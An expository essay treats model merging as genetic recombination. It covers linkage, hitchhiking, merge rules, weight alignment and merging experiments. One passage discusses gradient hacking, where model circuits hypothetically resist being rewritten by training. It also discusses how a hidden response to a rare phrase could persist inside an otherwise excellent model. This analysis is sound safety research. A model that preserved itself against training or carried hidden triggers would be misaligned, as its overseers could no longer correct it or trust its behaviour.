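# Model merging as recombination: whether network components can spread on their own contribution

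## Why components of a model are kept or lost together

Model merging combines the weights of several trained neural networks into a new network. It resembles genetic recombination, the reshuffling of genes between parents in sexual reproduction. Recombination can allow a useful gene to spread without the rest of the poor genome in which it arose, and it can separate a harmful gene from the beneficial genes that helped it persist. It is less clear whether merging has the same effect on the parts of a network, which depends on how the merge treats those parts and what developers measure afterwards.

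A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs are close to what the developers want. Fine-tuning trains a finished model, called the base, further on narrower material such as legal text or arithmetic problems. Developers who separately fine-tune the same base end up with somewhat different weights. Merging combines the weights of these models into a single network without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, attribute merging's success mainly to the shared base, because fine-tuning from one starting point moves the weights only a little and the models stay close enough for a mixture to work.

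Model merging is common. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, puts the number of models on the public repository Hugging Face above three million, most of them fine-tunes, merges or distillations (models trained on another model's output) of a few foundation models. Gilestro also matches terms from population genetics to populations of models, pairing recombination with merging. That seems right as a description of the operation, but it leaves open whether a single part of a network then spreads or disappears because of its own contribution. Much of recombination's importance in biology is that it lets this happen to individual genes.

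### Terms from population genetics

In genetics, a locus is a position in the genome, an allele is one of the forms that can occur there, and a genotype is the full set of alleles an individual carries. In a network, the counterpart of a locus is a component, which is any part that a merge can treat separately. A component can be a whole fine-tuning update, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a frozen base), a layer, a block of weights or a single weight. The counterpart of an allele is a version, which is one of the alternative settings of a component in different models. A version's host is the model in which training produced it, and a parent is any model that goes into a merge. A reasonable objection to this analogy is that networks have no marked gene positions, but a shared base partly solves this problem.

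The remaining definitions come, with little change, from *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (Neher and Shraiman, 2011), a review of how selection acts on many genes at once. Loci on one chromosome are linked, meaning that they are inherited together until a crossover, an exchange of stretches between paired chromosomes, separates them. For models, linkage is the tendency of components from one host to stay or go together. Recombination breaks linkage by combining components from different hosts in one new model. Hitchhiking is the spread of a component because it is linked to a useful one, whatever its own effect. A version's average effect, the measure of its own contribution, is the change in score it brings, averaged over the combinations in which it occurs. Epistasis occurs when a component's effect depends on which other components accompany it, as when an update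 improves arithmetic in one model and damages it in another.

Neher and Shraiman also supply the arithmetic. Let sᵢ be +1 if a genotype carries one version at locus i and −1 if it carries the other. Any score F then splits into a sum:

F = F̄ + Σ fᵢsᵢ + Σ fᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + …

F̄ is the mean over all combinations. Each fᵢ is half the average effect of switching locus i, with all combinations of the other loci weighted equally. Each fᵢⱼ measures how far the effect of a pair of versions differs from the sum of their separate effects. All terms after the fᵢ terms are epistasis.

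### A worked example

Suppose a base model scores 50 on a test. A single fine-tuning run produces component *a*, which adds 4 points, and component *x*, which subtracts 6, so the fine-tuned model scores 48.

A developer who has to choose between the two finished models keeps the base, because 50 beats 48, and loses *a* with the rest of the carrier. On the evidence available the choice is correct. One number per model cannot separate a gain of 4 from a loss of 6. Things change if the developer can build and score all four combinations:

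| | without *x* | with *x* |
|---|---|---|
| without *a* | 50 | 44 |
| with *a* | 54 | 48 |

The best model is now the one with *a* alone, at 54 points. The average effect is +4 points for *a* and −6 for *x*. Each effect is the same whether or not the other component is present, so the formula becomes F = 49 + 2sₐ − 3sₓ, with no pair term.

The same calculation fails with only the two original models. The model with *a* scores 48 and the model without it scores 50, so *a* appears to lower the score by 2 points, and so does *x*. An average over existing combinations measures a component's own contribution only if the component has appeared alongside different components, and a newly trained update has appeared in only one model.

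The difference compounds when the choice repeats. In the model of selection that Neher and Shraiman use, each round multiplies a genotype's share by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by e^0.1, or about 1.1, each round. If *a* and *x* stay together, the odds of finding either one in a model are multiplied by 0.82 each round, because the pair trails the base by 2 points. If the two mix freely, the odds are multiplied by 1.49 for *a* and by 0.55 for *x*.

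Linkage can also help the bad component spread. If *a* adds 10 points instead of 4, the carrier scores 54, beats the base and spreads with *x* inside it, although *x* still lowers the score by 6 points. This is called hitchhiking, and in populations without sex it requires only that the net fitness of the genotype stays positive, according to *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*.

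Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, studied hitchhiking using a mutator, an allele that raises the mutation rate of the genome that contains it. In asexual yeast with two sets of chromosomes, strains with the mutator became more common in every population, and in some they almost completely took over within 150 generations. In the corresponding sexual populations, the mutator declined toward loss. But it also declined in asexual yeast with a single set of chromosomes, and it immediately reduced fitness by enough to explain its decline. So linkage makes hitchhiking possible, but a harmful allele spreads this way only if the alleles linked to it are beneficial enough to outweigh the harm.

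### Where linkage arises in AI development

Within a training run, linkage of this sort hardly arises. Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes for every weight how the loss (the measure of error) would respond to a small change in that weight, and shifts the weight accordingly:

Δwᵢ = −η ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here L is the loss and η sets the step size. Every weight gets its own signal. If a developer keeps training the model that scores 48, using data where the damage shows, the updates will tend to undo *x* and leave *a* in place, without the developer having to build the four combinations first.

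Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Dropout* that each weight's derivative is valid only for what the other units are currently doing. Units can therefore come to rely on correcting one another's mistakes, which they call co-adaptation. Their remedy, dropout, switches off a random selection of units for each training example, often half of a hidden layer, so that each unit has to be useful in many contexts. A theory of the role of sex in evolution partly motivated the method.

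In one comparison, they trained two small networks, each with 256 hidden units, to reproduce images of handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without. The units in the dropout network seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while no unit in the other network seemed to detect anything meaningful on its own. Yet the two networks had similar test errors. Somebody who wants to move part of a network into another needs to know how well that part works alone, and test error did not show this.

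When people choose which finished model to reuse, they choose between whole models. A company picks a base for its product, a laboratory picks one of several training runs to continue, or a hobbyist downloads whichever model leads a ranking. They compare a few scores, often along with price or licence, and take the entire file of weights. Their choice therefore favours or disfavours every weight in a model by the same factor, whatever the weight contributes. With one score per model, comparing ten models gives only ten scores, which is too few to distinguish the contributions of billions of weights.

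This is where linkage enters AI development. Later fine-tuning again gives each weight its own signal, but only for behaviour that the new data exercise. Suppose *x* is a flaw in the model's Portuguese and the next owner fine-tunes on English contracts. The new data then produce almost no signal about *x*, so the flaw may well reach the next generation of models almost unchanged.

### Elmore's argument about recombination

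In *Genes did misalignment first* (2025), Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, explains why this arrangement would worry a biologist. Elmore describes recombination as the main technology of genetic alignment, keeping the success of single genes tied to the success of the organism.

Part of the argument is that natural selection acts on whole organisms, so it can remove a slightly harmful allele only if carriers leave few enough descendants for the difference to stand out from chance. Bacteria live in populations large enough for that. Bigger organisms generally live in smaller populations, where selection quickly removes only the most harmful alleles. Recombination helps by placing an allele on many different genetic backgrounds, so that selection can act on alleles separately.

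Elmore also argues that a group of alleles that always travelled together could persist by benefiting the group at the organism's expense. Meiosis, the cell division that produces sex cells, normally gives each allele an even chance of entering a given egg or sperm, and recombination keeps changing which alleles end up together. Except for selfish genetic elements, which beat those even odds, an allele can then succeed in the long run only by contributing to a fit organism. Elmore compares this to bringing new people into a government or company to keep an unchanged team from drifting away from the institution's purpose.

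Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) formalised the point about separate judgement in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*. They defined an allele's mixability as a measure of how well it performs across different combinations, and showed by numerical iteration that selection with sex favours it. Without sex, selection favours the fittest combinations instead. Biologists had long treated the break-up of lucky combinations as the great drawback of sex, which any theory of its advantages had to explain away. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) treats that break-up as the central feature.

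Elmore states that there is "no direct analogy to recombination in gradient descent", which seems right as a statement about training. Gradient descent can evaluate weights separately without recombination because it computes a signal for each one, but it has no step that breaks up groups of weights that have come to depend on one another. Dropout partly does this by temporarily removing units from a network, but it never replaces them with versions from another model. Neither method helps with choosing between finished models, where selection acts on each model as a whole and can't separate the contributions of its components.

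For alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, the concern is that a part of a model that does not serve the whole could persist because of its host. Elmore discusses gradient hacking, a hypothetical process in which part of a model influences its own training in a way that preserves it. Elmore speculates that some circuits might resist rewriting, for instance because updates do not reach them or because any disturbance to them raises the loss. Hitchhiking requires much less, since a component needs no resistance if the training data never exercise it and its host is good enough for people to keep copying. An example would be a hidden response to a rare phrase inside an otherwise excellent model.

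Recombination alone would not solve this, because it selects components only on what the score measures. If *x* causes harm elsewhere without changing the test score, separating *x* from *a* gives nobody a reason to drop *x*.

### Four requirements

Merging can let components spread on their own contribution, as recombination does for alleles, only if four conditions hold. Merges must form new combinations of components, and someone must score those combinations. Each component's effect must be fairly stable from one host model to another, and the selected components must be passed on intact.

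Mixing two models does not automatically produce new combinations of components. In the example, the merge has to be able to produce a model with *a* but without *x*. A rule that takes the same share of everything from a given parent keeps *a* and *x* together and weakens both.

Scoring matters because merging alone only shuffles components. The number of possible combinations grows quickly (twenty components with two versions each allow 1,048,576), but testing a sample of them can be enough to favor the better version of a component. In *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020) simulated one generation of selection in a population of 2,000 with 16 loci and two alleles at each, which makes 65,536 possible genotypes. They gave every genotype a random fitness, then adjusted the values so that one allele at a chosen locus was better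 on average by a fixed percentage. With an advantage of about 1.1%, the better allele increased in frequency in 58% of trials, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, after selection had tested 4.3% of the genotypes. With an advantage of 8% or more, and with random variation in reproduction removed from the simulation, it increased in 98% to 100% of trials.

But the sample has to contain different combinations of alleles. To show that sex was responsible, Vasylenko and colleagues also started populations from two clones with opposite alleles at every locus. Without sex, such a population has only those two genotypes, however large it is. A developer with one base model and one carrier likewise has only two combinations of components to compare.

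How stable a component's effect is across hosts depends on epistasis. If the model with both components in the example scored 60 instead of 48, *x* would lower the score by 6 points on its own and raise it by 6 beside *a*. Its average effect would be zero, which describes neither case, and a developer who judged *x* by its effect in one host would be wrong about the other. Selection can still act on an average effect under such conditions, as it did in the simulation by Vasylenko and colleagues, where random fitness values produced plenty of epistasis. But the average is then a poor predictor of what the component will do in the next model.

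Neher and Shraiman describe how selection on single alleles can break down. When recombination is frequent and selection is weak, alleles become more or less common according to their average effects. When selection is too strong relative to the rate of recombination, alleles at different loci become strongly correlated and selection acts on whole genotypes. The threshold depends on the amount of epistasis. Above it, whether an allele spreads depends mostly on the combination it happens to be in. This can happen in crosses between strains that evolved in isolation, because their differences have never been combined before. Separately fine-tuned models look more like such strains than like members of one interbreeding population, even if their common base makes them close relatives.

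Another reason for caution is that most networks lack a long history of recombination. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues argue in *Sex, mixability, and modularity* that sex itself causes genes to have separate effects on fitness. If they are right, the effects of genes are fairly stable partly because genes have been recombined for so long.

In Darwin's time, offspring were commonly thought to be a blend of their parents. Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that a rare favourable variant would then be halved at every cross and disappear before selection could establish it. The objection does not apply to genes, because an allele is passed on whole or not at all. Gilestro revives it for models, with good reason, since a weight is a number and can take any value between those of its parents. Averaging the carrier of *a* with a model that lacks it leaves half of the update. After three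 such merges an eighth remains, and if the score scales with the size of the update, the original 4 points have become half a point.

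## Choosing the component and checking that the parents match

Whether *a* survives a merge without *x* depends on the merge rule, but also on a choice that comes before it. Someone has to decide which parts of the network the merge will treat separately. If *a* and *x* lie inside the same part, no merge rule can keep one and drop the other. The main candidates, from coarse to fine, are:

| Component | Alternative versions | What stays linked inside it |
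|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Whole updates from different fine-tuning runs, or no update | Everything the run changed |
| Adapter | Different adapters for one base, or none | Everything the adapter learned, in every layer it touches |
| Layer | The same-numbered layer in different models | All the units in that layer |
| Contiguous block | The same stretch of weights in different models | Every weight between two cuts |
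| Single weight | Different values at one position | Nothing |
| Singular direction | Present or absent, at some strength | A pattern of changes across a whole weight matrix |

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, computed weight by weight:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Adding τ to the base gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding several task vectors to one base is called task arithmetic, which *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024) describes as an intuitive way to change a model's performance on particular tasks. Three fine-tunes allow only eight combinations of task vectors, so a developer can score them all. But *a* and *x* came from the same training run and are in the same task vector, so a developer can't build the worked example's four-way table from task vectors alone.

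An adapter has the same drawback, although it is easier to handle because it comes as a separate file. The most common type, LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. Only the product affects the model. Any invertible matrix M gives (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA, so two adapters with identical effects can contain quite different numbers. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately gives

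¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

and the two middle terms combine halves that never trained together. It is safer to treat the product as the component.

### Layers and the circuits that cross them

Layers allow far more combinations, since two parents with 32 layers each could produce more than four billion children. Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, that later layers take as input. A circuit, which is a group of units that together produce a behaviour, can extend over several layers.

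Suppose fine-tuning has taught an early layer to mark contract clauses that contain a deadline, and a later layer to mention the deadline whenever the mark is present. If u is the strength of the mark and v the strength of the response, the effect on the answer is u × v. Both are 0 in the base and 1 in the fine-tuned model. A child that takes only one of the two layers from the fine-tuned parent gets 1 × 0 = 0, so it has half a circuit and none of the benefit. In the notation used earlier, with s = +1 for the fine-tuned version of a layer and −1 for the base version,

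F = ¼ + ¼sᵤ + ¼sᵥ + ¼sᵤsᵥ

The pair term is as large as either single term. Each layer has an effect of 0 without the other layer and 1 with it, so the average effect of ½ is wrong in both cases.

Moving the two layers together would keep the circuit intact, but it would also link everything else in them. This trade-off applies to every choice of component. Smaller components reduce linkage but split more of the structures that work only as a whole, which increases epistasis.

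### Blocks, single weights and directions

A merge doesn't have to follow layer boundaries. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, treat all the weights of a model as one long array and cut it at a position s:

θ_child = [ f_m(θ_A, θ_B) before s, f_{1−m}(θ_A, θ_B) from s onward ]

Here f_m blends the two parents in a proportion set by m. When m is 0 or 1, the child takes everything on one side of the cut from one parent and everything on the other side from the other parent, as in a crossover between chromosomes. When m is 0.5, both sides get the same mixture, so the cut makes almost no difference. The search for good merges also changes the position of the cut.

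A randomly placed cut is more likely to separate two weights the further apart they are in the array, just as linkage between genes weakens with distance along a chromosome. But the order of the array reflects how software stores the model. If the two halves of the deadline circuit were in distant layers, a cut could easily separate them, however much they depended on each other.

If the component is a single weight, there is no linkage left inside it. TIES and DARE, two widely used merge rules, both work at this level. According to Khan and colleagues, TIES resolves conflicts between the signs of the changes that different parents made to a weight, while DARE removes randomly chosen fine-tuning changes and can in some cases remove 90% to 99% of them without losing the performance that fine-tuning gained. This suggests that what a model learns in fine-tuning is usually spread thinly over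 many weights, with a lot of redundancy. If so, no single weight is *a*, and the average effect of one weight will mostly be close to zero.

A singular direction is small in a different sense. The change to one weight matrix can be written as a sum,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each term responds to one pattern in the input (v), produces one pattern in the output (u) and has a strength (σ). Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, found that a few such terms hold most of a typical task vector, and used them both to compress updates and to reduce interference between tasks. As a component, a direction has the advantage of keeping together weights that act together, at least within one matrix.

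A direction's weakness as a component is that it has no fixed position. The strongest direction in one model generally lies at an angle to the strongest direction in another, so the two are not alternatives as two alleles are. A merge can include a direction or leave it out, but it can't simply swap it for its counterpart. The best available substitute for a shared position is a measure of how much the parents' directions overlap. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares the ten strongest directions of each parent as a group.

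### Whether networks have matching positions

Choosing any of these components except the singular direction means assuming that a part of one model has a counterpart in the other, and that assumption may be wrong. Recombination depends on homologous chromosomes, which carry the same genes in the same order, so a crossover can exchange a stretch for its counterpart and still leave the offspring with one copy of each gene it needs. Networks have no obvious equivalent of homologous chromosomes. The 5,000th weight of one model may help to detect edges while the 5,000th weight of another does something unrelated.

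This objection is correct for networks that started from different random weights, but much weaker for fine-tunes of one base model. Homologous chromosomes match because they descend from a common ancestor, and these fine-tunes match for the same reason. Every weight in one fine-tune has a counterpart in the other that began training at the same value and with the same neighbours.

Researchers test this with the loss barrier, which Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define as

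B = max over λ of [ L(λθ_A + (1−λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1−λ)L(θ_B) ]

with λ between 0 and 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture of two models has a higher loss than the same mixture of their separate losses. If it is near zero, the models are linearly mode connected, and every blend of them works about as well as they do.

*Model Merging*, by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, describes an experiment in which two copies of a partly trained network continue training with different random noise. If the network was trained for long enough before it was copied, the finished copies are linearly connected, unlike networks trained independently from the start. Pretraining on a large image collection also removed the barriers between models that were then fine-tuned on other images. Most merging today starts from a shared base, so the objection does not affect it much, though it still matters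 for combining models from different laboratories. Even with a shared base, merges lose performance as the number of tasks grows.

### Permutation and rescaling

Independently trained networks fail to match partly for a trivial reason. A layer's hidden units have no natural order. Anyone can renumber them without changing what the network computes, provided the weights into and out of each unit move with it. If P is the matrix that does the renumbering, then

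W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

gives a network with different weights and identical outputs. A layer of 512 units has more than 10^1,166 possible orders, and training from a random start settles on one of them by accident.

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units shows what this does to a merge. Each unit outputs max(0, z) for a weighted input z. In model A, unit 1 receives x₁ and has an outgoing weight of +1, while unit 2 receives x₂ and has an outgoing weight of −1, so the model outputs max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂). Model B computes the same function with the two units in the opposite order. Averaging the two models gives both units an input of (x₁ + x₂)/2 and an outgoing weight of zero, so the merged model outputs zero for every input.

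ReLU units can also be rescaled. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, so a weight of 3 in one model can have the same effect as a weight of 0.3 in another. If the components are single weights, matching them by position therefore means little until both models use the same order and scale for their units.

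Alignment tries to undo these differences before merging. Weight matching looks for the renumbering of units that makes one model's weights most similar to the other's. Finding the best renumbering is computationally intractable for large networks, so the usual algorithm improves one layer at a time. Activation matching runs the same inputs through both models and pairs the units that respond alike. Learned matching uses gradient descent to adjust the aligning transformation, directly lowering the merged model's loss.

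Researchers have studied permutation symmetry since at least 1990, according to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), and a 2022 conjecture held that most pairs of independently trained networks would be linearly connected once a suitable permutation had aligned them. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* also cites a finding that very wide networks tend to connect without alignment, because the merged network behaves increasingly like an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are averaged. That would be good for performance but a poor imitation of recombination, because the child would hold both parents' versions side by side and neither would replace the other.

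### Alignment in transformers

Transformers have more symmetries than simple networks. Attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text, can swap places without changing the network's output. Within a head, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves the output unchanged. The whole residual stream can also be rotated, if every layer's weights are rotated to match.

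These symmetries affect the choice of component. A head's query and key matrices have meaning only together, and a merge that takes them from different, unaligned parents splits the pair. Exchanging a whole layer is also risky, because the layer was trained on inputs in its original network's coordinates.

Theus and colleagues tested how much the wider symmetries matter, using small vision transformers and small GPT-2-style language models that they trained from different starts. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the approach to larger public models, and let both parents move toward a shared set of coordinates instead of fitting one to the other. Their barriers were:

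| Alignment | Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2 | Pythia, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 | 4.75 |
| Learned, with only permutations in the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 | not tested |
| Learned, with wider symmetries | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The barriers in the last column are easier to judge as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain. A barrier of 4.60 means that the worst blend has about a hundred times the perplexity of its parents, while a barrier of 0.23 means that its perplexity is about 26% higher than theirs. Weight matching alone gave no useful improvement at this size.

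The positions of independently trained transformers can be matched fairly well, but the matching takes data and further optimisation, and may not always work. Li and Shen found a notably higher barrier for OLMo-7B than for a Pythia model of similar size, and their method needs parents with compatible architectures, dimensions and tokenisation (the way a model divides text into pieces). A low barrier between two general language models shows only that a blend of them remains a good language model, not that any particular component would keep its effect in a new host.

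### Gilestro's compatibility experiments

Alignment removes differences in how two networks encode a function. Gilestro asked what remains when the functions themselves differ. The experiments used small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 512 units, and an alignment procedure that combined renumbering and exact rescaling. Gilestro first checked that the procedure could recover a network from a renumbered and rescaled copy. The barrier here is how much higher the error is for the average of two networks than for the networks themselves.

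For two networks trained on the same task, alignment reduced the barrier from 0.04 to 0.001. For two networks trained on the same images but with different names for some classes, alignment reduced the barrier from 0.502 to 0.497. As the share of classes with conflicting names rose, the merged model's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

The conflicting-label result is unsurprising, since a model can't give two answers to one image and a merge must therefore be wrong by at least one parent's labels. But the result helps distinguish two reasons a merge can fail. The parents' positions may not match, or, in genetic terms, the parents may hold different alleles at matching positions. The conflicting networks have the second problem. A child can carry either parent's allele, but averaging gives it something in between, which in this case doesn't work for either set of labels.

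The same-task result is less secure than it looks, because Gilestro describes the two networks as starting from different initialisations in the main text but as forks of a shared base in the methods section. Forks of one base should already match, which would fit the starting barrier of only 0.04. Theus and colleagues, and Li and Shen, provide stronger evidence that alignment can match unrelated networks.

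Gilestro also tested whether training networks separately is enough to make them incompatible. Each network in a pair learned classes that the other did not, under a different input convention, for up to 6.4 times as long as the base had trained. The barrier after alignment stayed at zero. Each specialist scored about 0.50 alone, and the network made by averaging the two scored 0.955 at every length of training.

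Gilestro treats this as a strong case of useful parts from different parents combining in one child, but some of the gain could be a return to what the base model could already do. Each specialist had "forgotten" the other's classes, which implies that the base once knew them, and averaging halves each specialist's departure from the base. Comparing the merged model with the base would show how much of the gain this explains.

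Language models showed a similar pattern in three training runs. Gilestro taught pairs of adapters opposite conventions for an ambiguous request, such as sorting a list without specifying the order. At full conflict, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on those requests, against 0.23 to 0.25 for the parents. When the adapters were trained on separate tasks, the merged models' score on the parents' tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.95 as training increased from 1 to 12 epochs (passes through the data). Zhou and colleagues note that other researchers have found that overtraining specialists harms merging, so this last result may not hold outside Gilestro's settings.

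### Predicting damage from the parents

If conflict ruins a merge, we should be able to detect it beforehand. Gilestro built 39 pairs of adapters, from 13 training conditions with three runs each. The conditions varied how far the parents' conventions conflicted, how much non-conflicting training data they shared, and how long they trained. Gilestro then measured the merge penalty, which is the accuracy lost by merging the parents instead of sending each task to the parent trained on it.

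The share of test questions on which the parents gave different answers had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the penalty. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) The correlation fell only to between 0.35 and 0.40 when Gilestro predicted each condition from the others. Counting only the disagreements in which both parents were confident gave a correlation of 0.46, almost no improvement on 0.45.

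Weight cosine, which measures whether two updates point in the same direction, initially predicted worse merges only because it reflected shared training prompts. In a first set of pairs that varied only conflict and training time, it was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60 between more similar updates and worse merges. But the conflicting parents had also trained on the same prompts, which makes updates similar whether or not the answers conflict. When Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts without conflict, the correlation fell to 0.03.

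A correlation of 0.45 is enough to decide which pairs to examine first, but not to approve a merge. With 39 pairs, the differences between individual predictors were too small to be statistically significant. Other work also supports looking at what the parents do, and not only at their weights. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found that similarity between the parents' hidden states (their internal activity on given inputs) tracked merging success better than conflict between their weight changes did.

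Zhou and colleagues computed 28 measures on 190 pairs of vision models and tested how well they predicted merging success under five merge rules. No single measure was sufficient, and some were associated with success under one rule but failure under another, which suggests that compatibility depends on both the pair and the rule. Measures of gradient alignment, which show whether the parents' tasks call for similar changes to the weights, were the most consistent predictors.

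### Checks before a merge

A developer should first check whether both parents come from the same version of one base model. If they do, and neither has since had its architecture or tokeniser changed, their weights correspond position by position and alignment is usually unnecessary. If they don't share a base, the developer needs to align them before merging. The aligned copy should give the same outputs as the original, because a correct alignment changes how the weights are arranged but not what the network computes. Gilestro's test is also easy to repeat. The developer scrambles a copy of one parent and checks whether the alignment procedure recovers the original.

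The next step is to measure the barrier by scoring a few blends of the parents, for example at every tenth of the way from one to the other, on material from each parent's own task. A high barrier between models from different starting points suggests poor alignment, and better alignment may fix it. If the barrier stays high after a well-tested alignment, or appears between fine-tunes of one base, conflict is the more likely cause.

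The developer should then put the same questions to both parents and read the answers on which they differ. Some differences are harmless because one parent lacks the knowledge to answer, but others reveal incompatible conventions. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) found that the same merge can look clean or conflicted depending on the input, and that a twenty-fold contrast was hidden in the training format but visible in a chat format the models had not trained on. The developer should therefore ask the questions in at least one format besides the one used in training.

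The planned component boundaries are also worth checking. Matrices that matter only as a product, such as a head's query and key matrices or the two halves of an adapter, belong in one component, and so do layers known to share a circuit. If the parents use conflicting conventions, the developer has to choose one before merging, and either retrain the other parent to follow it or leave out that parent's version.

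## What averaging, task arithmetic and TIES do to a component

Once the parents match, the merge rule determines how much of each component reaches the child. To work like recombination, a rule would have to pass on each version of a component whole or not at all, regardless of what else its parent contained. Selection could then act on each version separately. The common merge rules don't select components themselves, because none of them uses a score. Each treats a component according to another property, such as its size or the number of parents that have it. How much this matters depends on how well that property predicts the component's contribution.

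### Averaging

Averaging takes the mean of the parents' weights, position by position. For N parents fine-tuned from one base, this is the same as adding the mean of their task vectors to the base:

θ_merged = (1/N) Σ θᵢ = θ_base + (1/N) Σ τᵢ

When N parents are averaged, an update that only one of them holds reaches the child at 1/N of its size. If k parents hold the same update, the child gets k/N of it. How much of a component the child gets depends on how many parents have it, regardless of how useful it is. Averaging the carrier in the worked example with its base halves both *a* and *x*. If the effects scale with the size of the update, the child scores 50 + 2 − 3 = 49, and the developer is no closer to a model with *a* alone.

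Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this shrinking in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*. They used three agents that other researchers had specialised from the same 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs instead of showing it correct ones. The coding agent differed from the base model in only 3.2% of its weights, compared with 46.2% for the agent that used software tools and 54.3% for the one that handled long texts. Some of these changes were unique, meaning that the same weight had not changed in either of the other agents.

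Adding only one agent's unique changes to the base significantly improved performance on that agent's own tasks and did almost no harm on the others. Shrinking those changes to a third of their size, as averaging three models would, made performance on the agent's own tasks drop sharply.

They call this signal dilution. Their remedy averages only the weights that at least two agents changed, and keeps changes unique to one agent at full size or somewhat larger. The merged model had the highest average score over 12 tasks, above even the original specialists. This is closer to how alleles are inherited, because a change found in only one parent is passed on undiminished. But that depends on whether another parent also changed the same weight by more than 0.00001, which has little to do with what the change contributes.

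### Blending inheritance and rare items

Gilestro equates this dilution with blending inheritance, the view of heredity behind Jenkin's objection to Darwin. As Gilestro notes, M. Bulmer showed in 2004 that Jenkin's arithmetic fails even under blending if new mutations keep producing the rare variant.

Models may have an equivalent of recurrent mutation, since many developers train for the same skills. If eight of ten parents acquired a skill through similar updates, averaging keeps about four fifths of it, whereas a skill found in only one parent shrinks to a tenth.

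Gilestro also proved a proposition about rare items (facts, capabilities or ways of behaving) in a simplified model of inheritance, where a child learns from samples of its parents' output. Each of N parents independently has a given item with probability q, and a parent that has it produces it in a fraction p of its output. The child's n samples come either from one parent chosen at random or from an equal mixture of all N.

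The item's expected share of the child's samples is q × p in both cases. If the item is so rare that n × p is far below 1, its probability of surviving is also nearly the same. Mixing makes the item up to N times more likely to be present but correspondingly less frequent when it is present, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose each of five parents has a 20% chance of holding the item, and the child learns from 100 samples. If a parent with the item produces it once in a thousand outputs, the item reaches the child 1.9% of the time when all the samples come from one random parent and 2.0% of the time when they come from a mixture of all five. If such a parent produces it once in twenty outputs, the chances are 20% and 49%. Averaging is safer for common items because it avoids relying on one parent that may lack the item. It also takes fewer samples from each parent, but a parent with the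 item would have supplied about five copies in 100 samples, and one copy is enough.

The proposition applies to averaged weights only by analogy, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. It still shows that averaging cannot favour a useful item over an equally rare useless one. Gilestro simulated a different operator, which keeps each item at the frequency it has in the parent that holds it most strongly. This operator retained more of the rare items with each added parent, but it needs a verifier to identify the strongest parent for each item, so its advantage comes partly from information that averaging lacks.

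### When the average beats its parents

In practice, that operator is routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the one trained for it. Gilestro compared routing with averaging, using adapters for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On deliberately hard versions of these tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter base, averaging scored 0.41, level with the best single specialist. Routing scored 0.50 and was ahead in all three training runs. The gap was wider with an unrelated 1.7-billion-parameter base, where routing scored 0.33 and averaging scored 0.17.

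Routing had no advantage on the easy versions of the tasks at 7 billion parameters. The averaged model already scored 1.00 on two of the three families. The base model could do these tasks without the specialists' training, so diluting what they had learned did no harm.

Gilestro explains the pattern by headroom, the difference between the averaged model's score and the score the specialists would get together if every question reached the right one. But this is almost the same quantity as routing's advantage, so it describes the gap more than it explains it. The more informative finding is that the gap appears where the base model is weak at the task, because the specialists' updates can then improve on the base, and averaging dilutes that improvement.

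Routing also isn't recombination. It never puts components from different hosts into one network, so everything inside a specialist stays linked.

Averaging puts components from different specialists into one network, and the merged network can outperform all of its parents. On the easy tasks, merges of three specialists scored 0.65 against 0.59 for the best specialist at 0.5 billion parameters, and 0.87 against 0.81 at 7 billion. With the unrelated 1.7-billion-parameter base, the scores were 0.66 and 0.61. Gilestro compares this to the Fisher–Muller effect in biology. Without sex, two useful variants that arise in different individuals can only compete until one disappears, whereas recombination can bring both together in one descendant.

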